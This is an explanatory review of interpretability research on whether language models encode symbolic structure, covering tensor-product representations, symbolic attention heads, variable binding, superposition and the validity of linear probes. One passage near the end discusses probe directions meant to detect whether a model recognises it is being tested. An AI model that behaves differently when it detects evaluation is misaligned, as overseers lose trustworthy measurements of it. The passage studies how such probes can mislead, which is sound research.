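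The researchers trained each of the 12 combinations ten times and fitted a TPR to each run under each of five role schemes, for a total of 600 TPRs. The bidirectional scheme had an average accuracy above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations and 0.973 in the other, the bottleneck transformer on reversal. The bag-of-words scheme did poorly throughout.

The best-fitting scheme was not the one with the most adjustable numbers, which matters because a more flexible formula usually fits better. Wickelroles distinguish 729 roles and bidirectional roles only 21, but the bidirectional scheme did better in every combination. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles are equal in number but often scored very differently, with left-to-right generally ahead for copying and right-to-left for reversal.

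The researchers also trained networks to put letters in alphabetical order, a task where input order is irrelevant. Bag-of-words roles now fitted at least reasonably well, as expected if networks encode order mainly when the task requires it. But the overall results were less clear, because the best scheme varied with the architecture and its average accuracy ranged from 0.871 for the ordinary transformer to 0.979. These networks may have only a rough version of TPR structure, or they may use roles that the researchers didn't try.

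*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) applied an earlier version of the method to recurrent networks that copied lists of digits, and it also had some clear failures. Bidirectional roles scored above 0.99 for a network that read from left to right. Only roles based on positions in a tree fitted a network that processed the digits as a tree. None of the six schemes worked well for a third network, which combined a left-to-right and a right-to-left reader. That network was also worse at copying, with an accuracy of 0.83, so it may never have learned a reliable code for order.

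### Full stops in language models

The results for language were much weaker in 2018. McCoy and colleagues fitted TPRs to four sentence encoders, networks that turned a sentence into a single vector. They then trained classifiers on the original vectors and checked how often the fitted vectors led to the same decisions. On three of the four tasks, including rating film reviews, structured roles had no marked advantage over a bag of words. They helped more in judging whether one sentence follows from another. For an encoder called SPINN, the decisions matched 76% of the time with tree roles and 58% with bag-of-words roles. The researchers guessed that these encoders combined a bag of words with some incomplete information about structure.

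The 2026 study of large language models uses a more demanding test, in which a decoder has to reproduce every word in order. These models produce a vector for every token at every layer, so McCoy and colleagues first had to choose which to study. They began with the vectors at the full stop ending a sentence, because the models process text from left to right and the full stop is the first token where the whole sentence is available.

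They studied seven open-weight models, from GPT-2-XL (2019) to Gemma-3-27b (2025), at five layers each. The inputs were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and sentences with more complex grammar. Language models have no separate decoder that reads only the full stop, so the researchers trained a six-layer transformer to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's vector. It reproduced every simple sentence perfectly. Its accuracy was typically above 85% for lists and above 50% for complex sentences, where a single wrong word counted as failure. The full stop's vector therefore holds much of the sentence, including its word order.

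The researchers then gave this decoder fitted vectors in place of the real ones. For simple sentences, a TPR with subject, verb and object roles had perfect accuracy. For lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. A scheme that defined each noun's role by the word before it did substantially worse, even though it had 301 roles to the bidirectional scheme's 12.

For complex sentences, the bidirectional scheme again did well, and the decoder was even more accurate with the fitted vectors than with the real ones. Roles based on grammar did substantially worse. The researchers suspected that this was because their decoder had to write the words in order, so they trained new decoders to output a grammatical analysis of the sentence, but bidirectional roles still did better. In these models, the full stop seems to encode mainly the sequence of words, which a TPR can represent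 as easily as a syntax tree. A sequence is a symbolic structure because it has elements in positions, but it isn't the grammatical structure a linguist would assign to the sentence.

A fitted vector can also be a good substitute without being a close copy. In Zhang and McCoy's small networks for copying and reversing lists, the decoder's success with fitted vectors averaged 99.97%, and those vectors reproduced about 94% of the variation in the real ones. In one network that reversed lists, the decoder made no errors although the fitted vectors reproduced only 83% of the variation. For the vectors at the full stops of simple sentences in three language models, Zhang and McCoy report only that the fitted versions reproduced over 60% of the variation. Up to 40% may therefore lie outside the fitted TPR. Some of it could be information unrelated to who did what to whom, and the replacement test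 can't detect anything that the decoder ignores.

### Replacing every input vector in GPT-OSS-20b

The full-stop experiments show what a newly trained decoder can get out of a language model's vectors, which may differ from what the model itself relies on. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in which the model had to work from the fitted vectors itself. They gave it six tasks:

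| Task | What the model had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | work out an expression with one multiplication and one addition | 7 + −6 × 3 gives −11 |
| Syllogisms | pick the first of four conclusions that follows from two premises | "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters" give "No gamblers are polite agents" |
| Code execution | predict the output of a Python function applied to a list | putting "Q" in front of the list S, M, V gives Q, S, M, V |
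| Passive | turn an active sentence into a passive one | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The poet was helped by the spy" |
| Tense | change a sentence from past to present | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The spy helps the poet" |
| Questions | turn a statement into a yes/no question | "The spy would help the poet" becomes "Would the spy help the poet?" |

The model's own accuracy was 0.76 on syllogisms, 0.94 on passives and above 0.96 on the other tasks. For each task, the researchers fitted a separate TPR to each of the 25 layers. They then replaced the vectors of all the input tokens at every layer with the fitted ones, keeping only the instructions and worked examples that were identical in every prompt. The model therefore had no original copy of the problem in any layer and had to answer from the fitted vectors.

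Under the most successful scheme, each token's vector holds that token and all the earlier ones, each paired with a role specific to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" would contain three pairs: "the" as the subject's article, "spy" as the subject noun and "helped" as the verb. Roles also depend on which token's vector they are in, so "spy" has a different role in the vector for "helped" than in the vector for "poet". With this scheme, the model's average accuracy was close to normal on all six tasks. The largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

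Two other schemes assumed that each vector holds only its own token. They did worse than the full scheme, which suggests that a token's vector combines several pairs.

In the arithmetic task, the fitted vectors could not have contained the answers. Each number in the expression contributes to the sum independently of the other numbers' values, so the formula has no way to multiply −6 by 3. The model still had to do the multiplication. The roles in the language tasks rely more on outside information, since a label such as "adjective modifying the object" comes from a parser that the researchers wrote. But a scheme based only on word positions did nearly as well in those tasks, so the high scores can't depend much on the parser.

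The number of roles is also a possible confound. In five of the six tasks, the winning scheme had the most roles. In code execution, it had 3,771, while the position-based scheme for all earlier tokens had 1,329. But in the sixth task, syllogisms, the winner had fewer roles than the position-based scheme (1,772 versus 1,956), and in code execution a task-specific scheme with only 99 roles did slightly better than the position-based one. Extra roles alone therefore don't explain the results, though they may account for part of the winner's narrow lead in the language tasks.

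### The same structure in a game-playing network

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for role-filler structure in OthelloGPT, a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from 20 million game transcripts. The transcripts contained only moves, but earlier researchers had found that linear probes could read the state of the board from the model's activation vectors. Lee and colleagues treated the 64 squares as roles and the three possible states of a square (empty, occupied by the current player or occupied by the opponent) as fillers.

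They trained a probe that turns an activation vector into a matrix and then unbinds it with one shared set of square vectors and one shared set of state vectors. The probe was 99% accurate, the same as ordinary linear probes, but used 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. When they plotted the square vectors, the arrangement showed the board's rows and columns, although the probe's design contained no information about which squares were neighbours.

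The saving in size somewhat overstates the evidence. The linear probes use 64 × 3 = 192 directions, but the probabilities of three states depend only on the differences between their scores, so two directions per square, or 128 in all, would be enough. The smaller probe uses 52 × 2 = 104. Only the reduction from 128 to 104, a little under a fifth, therefore depends on structure shared among the squares.

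Unlike DISCOVER, which tries to build the whole vector from its supposed parts, a probe can succeed even if the information it reads out is a small part of what the vector holds. It is useful that two groups found role-filler structure with different methods, but both groups decided in advance what the roles and fillers were.

### Limits of the method

McCoy and colleagues deliberately chose their role schemes by hand. They wanted to know how networks encode structure, so they picked tasks where the structure was fairly clear. Earlier work had already let the fitted model learn its own roles, and they expect that something similar will be necessary for ordinary text, where nobody can list the roles beforehand.

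Their inputs are also narrow. Every arithmetic problem has the form a × b + c or a + b × c, with whole numbers from −9 to 9. The sentences come from small grammars with fixed word lists, and the programs use only five kinds of list function. A short conventional program could solve any of these tasks perfectly. The experiments therefore don't show how much of a network's processing has the form of a TPR when the input is a newspaper article, with its idioms and half-regular patterns.

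A good score doesn't identify a unique role scheme either. Bidirectional roles contain all the information in left-to-right roles, so they would also fit a network that only counted from the left. The fitted TPR must include whatever the decoder needs, but it may also include distinctions the network never makes. Using the same role schemes for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS-20b has the same problem, since different layers probably hold different parts of the information. Removing roles until the score fell would give a more exact answer, but the researchers didn't try this.

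The type of binding is similarly uncertain. The other main ways to bind vectors, such as holographic reduced representations, are all special cases of a TPR followed by a linear map, so DISCOVER would fit any of them. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they claim only that fillers and roles combine by multiplication and the resulting pairs combine by addition, which is true of all these methods. A more serious problem is that DISCOVER can fit even a network that stores an unrelated vector for every filler-role pair, so the case for real binding depends on whether a fitted TPR also works for pairs withheld from the fitting.

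The fitted formula describes the finished vectors, not how the network produces them. Most networks have no component that computes a tensor product, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks carry out this operation step by step. They leave open how attention heads and other components produce vectors with this structure, how later layers use the structure, and how it develops during training.

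## The variable view: attention heads that operate on abstract variables

On the variable view, the symbolic primitives are steps that attention heads carry out, such as detecting that one item repeats another or copying whichever item fills a given position. If this view is right, the same heads should carry out these steps for any tokens, and the model's answers should depend on those heads.

The most detailed case for it is *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which concentrates on Llama-3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and the beginning of another:

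- iac ^ ilege ^ iac
- ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
- ks ^ ixe ^

The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "ks". Under the study's other rule, ABB, the last item repeats the middle one and the answer would be "ixe". The items are random tokens, so the model can't rely on what it has learned about particular words. The model answered 95% of these prompts correctly.

### The three kinds of head

An attention head measures relevance by matching one token's query vector with another token's key vector, and the information it passes on comes from a third vector, the value. Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the task with three kinds of head:

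- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the last item of each complete example. Their queries and keys match the final "iac" with the earlier "iac". The value they pass on gives the earlier item's position in the example, not its identity. This marks the final "iac" as an instance of variable A, and the final "ptest" gets the same mark.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They gather the marks from the two complete examples and predict that the next item will also be an A.
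- Retrieval heads, in later layers, use the predicted variable as a pointer. They attend to the item that holds A in the unfinished example and copy its token, "ks".

The last step works only if the model has already bound A to "ks". The researchers assume it does this by adding a vector for the variable to the vector at that token's position, whereas a TPR multiplies fillers by roles. Addition can be enough because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token, so the sums for "ks" and "ixe" don't mix.

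### Patching activations between prompts

To find the heads, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, which is a causal intervention known as patching. They built the prompts so that variables and tokens could change separately:

| Prompt | Complete examples | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | iac ilege iac; ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Different rule (ABB) | ilege iac iac; yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
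| Different token order (ABA) | iac ilege iac; ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

The original prompt and the different-rule prompt have the same answer, and their complete examples end in the same tokens. If a head carries only tokens, patching it from one prompt to the other should therefore change nothing. But if the head carries the variable, the patch should turn A into B and push the original prompt's answer towards "ixe", which is wrong for both prompts. The researchers used this test for symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads. For retrieval heads, they patched from the prompt with a different token order, which keeps the same rule and changes only the token to be copied.

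Each patch's score is how much it raised the logit of "ixe" relative to that of "ks", where logits are the raw values the model assigns to possible next tokens. A score of 1 means the patch multiplied the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. The strongest single heads scored roughly 0.5 for symbol abstraction and about 1 for symbolic induction and retrieval. A patch can have a positive score even if the model still answers "ks".

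The effects appeared in the predicted layers and positions. Changing the rule had an effect in early layers at the ends of the complete examples, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Changing the token had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. Only a small fraction of the model's 5,120 heads passed a significance threshold chosen to keep the chance of any false positive below 5%.

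### Attention, similarity and removal

The attention patterns also largely matched the proposal. At the last item of a complete example, symbol abstraction heads attended to the first item under ABA and the middle item under ABB. At the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads attended to the last items of the complete examples, and retrieval heads attended to the item the model was about to repeat.

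The researchers then compared the heads' outputs across many prompts. If a head represents variables, its outputs should be similar whenever the variable is the same, even if the tokens differ. If it represents tokens, the reverse should hold. The table shows how strongly the observed similarities correlated with each prediction:

| Head outputs | Same variable | Same token |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
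| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Symbol abstraction heads keep some information about the token. But a linear decoder trained on their outputs identified the variable 98.6% of the time in prompts that shared no tokens with its training prompts, and 98.1% of the time for symbolic induction heads. So part of the output represents the variable in the same way for any token. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that the model probably carries out their scheme approximately rather than exactly.

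Symbolic induction heads seem to look up which variable filled the same slot in earlier examples, which is simpler than continuing a sequence by working out what follows A and B. The ABA and ABB rules can't show whether the heads attend based on an item's place in its example or on the preceding variable, so a further test used four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB. The queries and keys matched the item's place much better (correlations of 0.63 and 0.73) than the preceding variable (0.33 and 0.29).

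Finally, the researchers removed heads in order of score, highest first. For each kind of head, the probability of the correct answer fell rapidly to zero. When they instead removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same effect. This shows that the model needs the high-scoring heads for the task, but not that those heads are specialised for variables, because the researchers did not test whether removing them also impaired other abilities.

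A model could produce all these results without having variables that it can combine in new ways. With only two rules, "the next item is an A" carries the same information as "copy the first item", so the model could be passing along just that one instruction.

### Other models and tasks

Repeating one of two random tokens is a narrow task, so results from it alone would be weak evidence for a general symbolic architecture. Yang and colleagues therefore tested 12 more models. With ten examples in the prompt, all nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families were nearly perfect at the task and had the three kinds of head in the expected order.

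The four GPT-2 models did poorly on the task. They had very few symbol abstraction heads under the ABA rule and none under ABB, which fits the idea that the task requires these heads. But some of their other heads passed the patching tests for symbolic induction and retrieval, so passing those tests is not enough to show that a head receives its variables from an earlier stage.

The researchers also gave Llama-3.1 70B two harder tasks. In letter-string analogies, the model had to change the last letter of a string to its successor ("i j k" to "i j l") or the first letter to its predecessor. In verbal analogies, it had to complete pairs of synonyms or antonyms. In patching tests on both tasks, the researchers again found symbol abstraction heads mainly in early layers, symbolic induction heads in middle layers and retrieval heads in later layers.

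The heads themselves were not always the same, though. Scores for symbolic induction heads had a correlation of 0.54 between ABA and ABB but −0.63 between synonyms and antonyms, so heads that scored high for synonyms tended to score low for antonyms. The letter strings also need a step that the three kinds of head can't supply, which is turning the retrieved "k" into "l". The patching results suggest that this happens in later layers, outside the attention heads. The evidence across tasks is therefore stronger for a shared order of operations than for one set of general-purpose parts.

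Research on function vectors raises doubts about how abstract the variables are. A function vector makes a model perform a task when researchers add it to the model's activations. The heads that produce these vectors are largely the same as the symbolic induction heads, and the two sets of head scores had a correlation of 0.86. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and past tenses, in four models. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended questions were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice questions.

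Opiełka and colleagues did find heads that represented a relation similarly in every format, but these were mostly not the heads that most affected the answers. In Llama-3.1 70B, the top 20 heads of each kind had none in common. In one test, the model had to give the opposite of "salty". A function vector from multiple-choice questions mainly made it more likely to write an opening bracket, while a vector from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 percentage points.

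These experiments didn't include the ABA task, so they are only indirect evidence about it. The decoder test on Llama changed the tokens but kept the prompt's layout the same, so it can't show that variable A would be encoded the same way in a different layout.

### What makes the mechanism emerge

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find out when such mechanisms appear. Webb also co-wrote the Llama study. The main network was a 12-layer transformer with the same design as GPT-2 Small and about 90 million parameters. Each prompt had one complete example and the first two items of another, such as A1 B1 A1 A2 B2, and the network had to predict the next item.

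Three heads in the first layer behaved like symbol abstraction heads. They attended from the last item of the example to its earlier copy, their outputs depended on the rule rather than the tokens, and patching them changed the answer as predicted. The same design can learn these heads from suitable data, so GPT-2's failure in the earlier study can't be due to its size or design alone.

To compare training conditions, Li and Webb averaged the network's activations at the last item of the example, separately for ABA and ABB prompts. They then subtracted one average from the activations in new prompts and added the other. The flip rate, a stricter measure than a shift in logits, is how often this made the network give the exact answer that the opposite rule requires.

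| Training condition | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 200 different training prompts | near 0% |
| 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary of 50 tokens | 0% |
| 100 tokens, two rules | 5% |
| 100 tokens, ten rules | 95% |
| 500 or more tokens | close to 100% |
| Any token can serve as A or B | 98% |
| Each token serves only as A or only as B | near 0% |

Networks trained on very few prompts failed to generalise. The last row is more informative. Its networks were almost perfect on new prompts that resembled their training data, but networks with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers swapped the roles at test time. If "iac" is always an A in training, a network can learn which tokens go with which role and never compare the items. A network can therefore be highly accurate on familiar kinds of prompt without having any variables.

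The effect of adding rules is less certain than it appears in the table, because the patterns also got longer, from three items in the original two rules to five in the ten. Li and Webb measured the flip rates for vocabulary size and number of rules when accuracy first reached 95%, but networks with small vocabularies developed high flip rates after much longer training. A tiny two-layer network trained on a vocabulary of 50 tokens already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy converged. The researchers suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

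Al-Saeedi and Härmä also found that a two-layer model can learn abstract templates (*Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, 2025). Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues proved that, for a class of yes-or-no tasks, transformers can generalise to unseen symbols but need extremely large amounts of training data (*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, 2024).

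The trained transformer reproduced only part of the scheme found in Llama, without the symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. It kept the two items of the unfinished example in separate parts of the final activation vector, one for A and one for B. Over successive layers, a rotation that depended on the rule moved the correct item into the part that determines the output. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules would produce the missing heads, but they haven't tested this.

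They also trained a plain multi-layer perceptron, which has no attention heads, and its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. This supports their conclusion that varied data matters more than architecture. It also means a high flip rate can't be evidence for any particular kind of head. The test detects a signal about the rule that is independent of the tokens and affects the answer. Nobody yet knows how the perceptron uses that signal.

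### Variables in short programs

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studied variables that have names in the input. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on 450,000 programs, each with 16 assignments and a query. If a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, a query about z should give 8. Such chains had up to four steps, and the other lines were distractors. The network was more than 99.9% accurate on new programs.

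The model reached this accuracy in stages. At first it guessed among the digits and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to answer with a number from the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56%. It learned to follow the chains only much later. Five more training runs from different random starts went through the same stages.

To trace the later mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 at the start of a chain to another digit and patched the resulting activations into the original program. The value moved from the "8" to the "b" in q = b, then to the "q" in z = q, and finally to the query. Attention heads did most of this transfer in layers 6 to 9, and one head took part in both the second and third steps. The researchers also found small parts of the activation vectors that encoded digits and variable names. Swapping only those parts had the predicted effect 92%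 of the time for digits and 87% for names.

As in the Llama study, some heads in this network route values according to variables, but the order of operations is different. Llama appears to predict a variable and then fetch its token at the end, while this network copies the value forward line by line. Its task is also easier in one respect, because the program supplies the variables, while Llama had to infer them from which items were the same.

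In a direct test of systematic combination, another copy of the network was trained without 10% of the possible pairings of variables and digits. It learned just as well and handled the missing pairings. The original network also remained accurate on chains of up to 13 steps, as long as the answer wasn't on one of the first two lines. The traced mechanism doesn't fully explain this, since a 12-layer network can't take 13 steps at roughly one layer per step. If the programs kept their usual length, a 13-step chain would also leave at most three distractor lines, so the network would have few wrong digits to choose from.

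The network never lost its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the digit still went almost directly to the end of the prompt, and the slower mechanism overrode the shortcut only when necessary. On programs much shorter or longer than those used in training, accuracy dropped sharply if the answer was on the first line but stayed high if it was on a later line. So even in a network trained entirely on symbolic programs, the variable-based procedure accounts for only some of the answers.

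The network also doesn't seem to keep a full table of variables and values, as an ordinary program interpreter would. Linear probes at the ends of lines recovered at most 31% of the assigned values and 9% of complete program states. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network tracks only the bindings it needs. But the probes would also have missed a table spread over several tokens or stored nonlinearly.

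## The distributed view: directions, graded features and linear probes

On the distributed view, a network doesn't need discrete primitives to succeed, because similar things get similar vectors and each unit helps to code many things at once. The closest thing to a primitive is a direction in activation space, and a concept can be present along its direction to any degree. The view would lose support if networks used only a few fixed values along most directions, or if their behaviour changed abruptly when a researcher moved an activation vector smoothly from one concept to another.

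David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland helped give the distributed view its modern form, chiefly in the 1986 volumes *Parallel Distributed Processing*.

### Why similar vectors help

Much of the appeal of distributed codes is how they generalise. Suppose a network codes "swift" as (3, 4), "fast" as (4, 3) and "onion" as (−4, 3), and an output unit computes a weighted sum of these numbers. When the network learns from an example containing "swift", the usual training rule changes the weights by a multiple of (3, 4). This shifts the output for any word in proportion to the dot product of that word's vector with (3, 4), which is 25 for "swift", 24 for "fast" and 0 for "onion". The output for "fast" therefore shifts 96% as much as the output for "swift", even though "fast" wasn't in the example, and the output for "onion" doesn't change. If each word had its own unit, training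 on one word would not affect the output for any other.

Natural language also has many blurred boundaries. Boleda, who thinks language models combine symbolic and distributed coding, points out that no firm rule governs the choice between "fast" and "swift". In "the frightened child", "frightened" could be a verb form (something frightened the child) or an adjective like "sad", and people who label texts by hand sometimes can't decide which. English speakers accept both "a group of students is crossing" and "a group of students are crossing". According to Boleda, computational linguists couldn't model word meaning at scale until they had distributed methods.

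Others go further, and Boleda's main example is Steven Piantadosi's 2024 article "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". She considers such all-or-nothing positions sterile. Pavlick's example of a learner with a strict agreement rule also shows that blurred data can't settle the question.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis makes the distributed view more precise. It is the proposal that a network codes each concept as a direction and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength:

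h = Σ a_i c_i, summed over the concepts,

where c_i is the direction for a concept and a_i is its strength.

Suppose a network reads reviews and represents "positive" as the direction (2, 1) and "about food" as (−1, 2). A review with a positivity of 3 and a food content of 1 has the vector 3 × (2, 1) + 1 × (−1, 2) = (5, 5). The two directions are at right angles, so each strength can be recovered separately by taking the vector's dot product with that direction and dividing by the direction's squared length, which is 5 for both. This gives (5 × 2 + 5 × 1)/5 = 3 for positivity and (−5 + 10)/5 = 1 for food. Subtracting 3 × (2, 1) from the vector leaves (−1, 2), which represents a review about food with no opinion in it.

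Such directions share some properties with symbols. The "positive" direction is the same in every review and can be added to any topic. But a positivity of 2.9 is as valid as 3, and there is no fixed value at which "positive" begins.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that transformers represent concepts linearly, despite their many nonlinear functions, because the parts that read the vectors do so through linear maps. Attention heads pass information on through linear maps, and another linear map produces the scores for the next token. A linear map can read a concept in every context only if the concept always lies in the same subspace.

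They tested this on small transformers that learned division modulo 97, replacing the usual linear output layer with a nonlinear one. In one run, the model was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe trained on the same vectors was only about 20% accurate. In other runs, the numbers formed a circle and the linear probe worked. The theorem behind the experiment is close to true by definition, because it covers only features that a linear map can decode. The experiment is more informative because it shows that a network can perform its task using a code that a linear probe mostly fails to decode.

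### More features than dimensions

A language model has to handle far more concepts than there are numbers in its activation vectors. Under the superposition hypothesis (Elhage and colleagues, 2022), it does this by giving concepts directions that overlap slightly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) writes the hypothesis as the same weighted sum of directions, with the conditions that there are many more directions than dimensions and that nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input.

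Three concepts can share two dimensions in this way. For example, "chess" could be (1, 0), "rain" (−0.5, 0.87) and "tax" (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the activation vector with a concept's arrow gives that concept's strength, with negative results treated as zero.

| Concepts present | Vector | "chess" | "rain" | "tax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chess | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
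| chess and rain | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that occurs alone can be read out exactly. When two occur together, each is read at half strength, and all three cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only if few of the concepts that share a space occur together. More concepts can occur together in spaces with thousands of dimensions, because these have room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles.

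The example also shows why single units are hard to interpret. The first number in the vector changes with all three concepts, so on its own it stands for none of them. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The hypothesis partly answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that the units of a distributed code usually represent nothing by themselves. If it is right, the meaningful parts of the code are directions, and the units are only the axes used to describe them.

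### Months on a circle

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) examines why language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a smooth curve. For example, January might be at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), with the other months in between. The twelve months share two dimensions, and the distance between two months reflects the time between them.

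Karkada and colleagues trace the circle to how often words appear near each other. For each pair of words, they compare the frequency with which the two occur together, P_ij, with the frequency expected by chance, P_i P_j. The resulting measure is approximately log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)). For two months, it depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and March score about the same as June and August. In a table of these scores, every row is therefore the same list shifted by one place, and any such table breaks down into waves of different frequencies. Word-embedding models, which learn one vector per word from these statistics, pick up the largest waves first. For months, the largest is the slowest, with one cycle per year. It contributes a cosine and a sine, so month m gets the coordinates

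(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

which lie on a circle. Faster waves add smaller ripples in other dimensions.

The learned month vectors still formed a circle in the correct order after the researchers deleted all the scores between pairs of months from a table based on Wikipedia. They left "May" out of this analysis. Other seasonal words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, a 2026 follow-up, extends the theory to other symmetries, including those among major and minor chords, and accounts for the circle of fifths in learned chord vectors.

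The proofs apply to word-embedding models, although the predicted shapes also match vectors from large language models. The proofs explain how the vectors come to be arranged, but not what a network does with the arrangement. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the arrangement can affect behaviour. When they moved a model's activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", its output probabilities changed smoothly. They propose replacing the sum of directions with a sum of positions on curved surfaces, or manifolds, with a single direction as the simplest case.

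### What a linear probe measures

Much of the evidence for directions comes from linear probes. To build one, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, runs the network on them and records the activation vector h at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits a classifier of the form

logits = Wh + b

and tests it on inputs that played no part in the fitting. W has one row of weights for each label, b is a list of constants, and the network itself stays unchanged.

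With only two labels, one row of weights is enough. In the review example, a probe for "positive" might have W = (0.4, 0.2) and b = −1.5. For the vector (5, 5), the logit is 2 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. A review with a positivity of 1 and a food content of 4 has the vector (−2, 9) and a logit of −0.5, which gives 38%. The food content doesn't affect the logit, because the probe's weights are at right angles to the food direction.

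*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, a 2026 study, applied probes to 25 models and 67 sets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probes succeeded on 9 sets for the weakest model, Pythia-14m, and 63 for the strongest, Qwen3-14B.

High accuracy on new inputs shows that the vectors contain information correlated with the label and that a linear map can extract it. It doesn't show whether the network encodes that information discretely. The probe above sorts reviews into two classes because the researcher supplied two labels, even though positivity in the example varies continuously. Accuracy alone also doesn't show how much the probe's own training contributed to the result.

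### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe learns by itself. Their main example was labelling words by part of speech, with 45 possible labels, using vectors from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random label wherever it occurred, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

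| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predict parts of speech almost equally well, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly any labelling, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes the word easier to identify.

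The control task is an imperfect test of a probe because the vector contains the word's identity, and a random label depends only on that identity. Good performance may therefore partly reflect the vector and not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

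Researchers still use control tasks. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes that tracked whether a running count was odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 50%.

Another check is to probe a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It describes a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, from which a probe read the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy. This is possible because a random network still preserves some information about the input words, and words alone are a fair guide to sentiment. The paper therefore recommends comparing every probe with one trained on a randomised copy of the network.

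### Is it the right property, and does it matter?

A probe can pass these checks and still track something other than the property it is meant to detect. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes for sentence structure become less accurate as the words they should connect get further apart. A misleading noun right next to the verb, like "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet are", can be enough to cause an error.

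The choice of prompts can matter even more. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined directions that supposedly show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers find such a direction by subtracting the average activations for ordinary prompts from those for prompts that announce a test. When Noël changed only the tasks inside the prompts, the directions were practically identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). With different wordings, the similarity fell to 0.37. Changing only the wording could also make awareness appear to rise or fall with model size.

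This is a problem for the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which a concept has the same direction in every context. However, about 27% of the directions' variance was common to all the wordings, which could reflect a shared core for the concept or something else the test prompts had in common.

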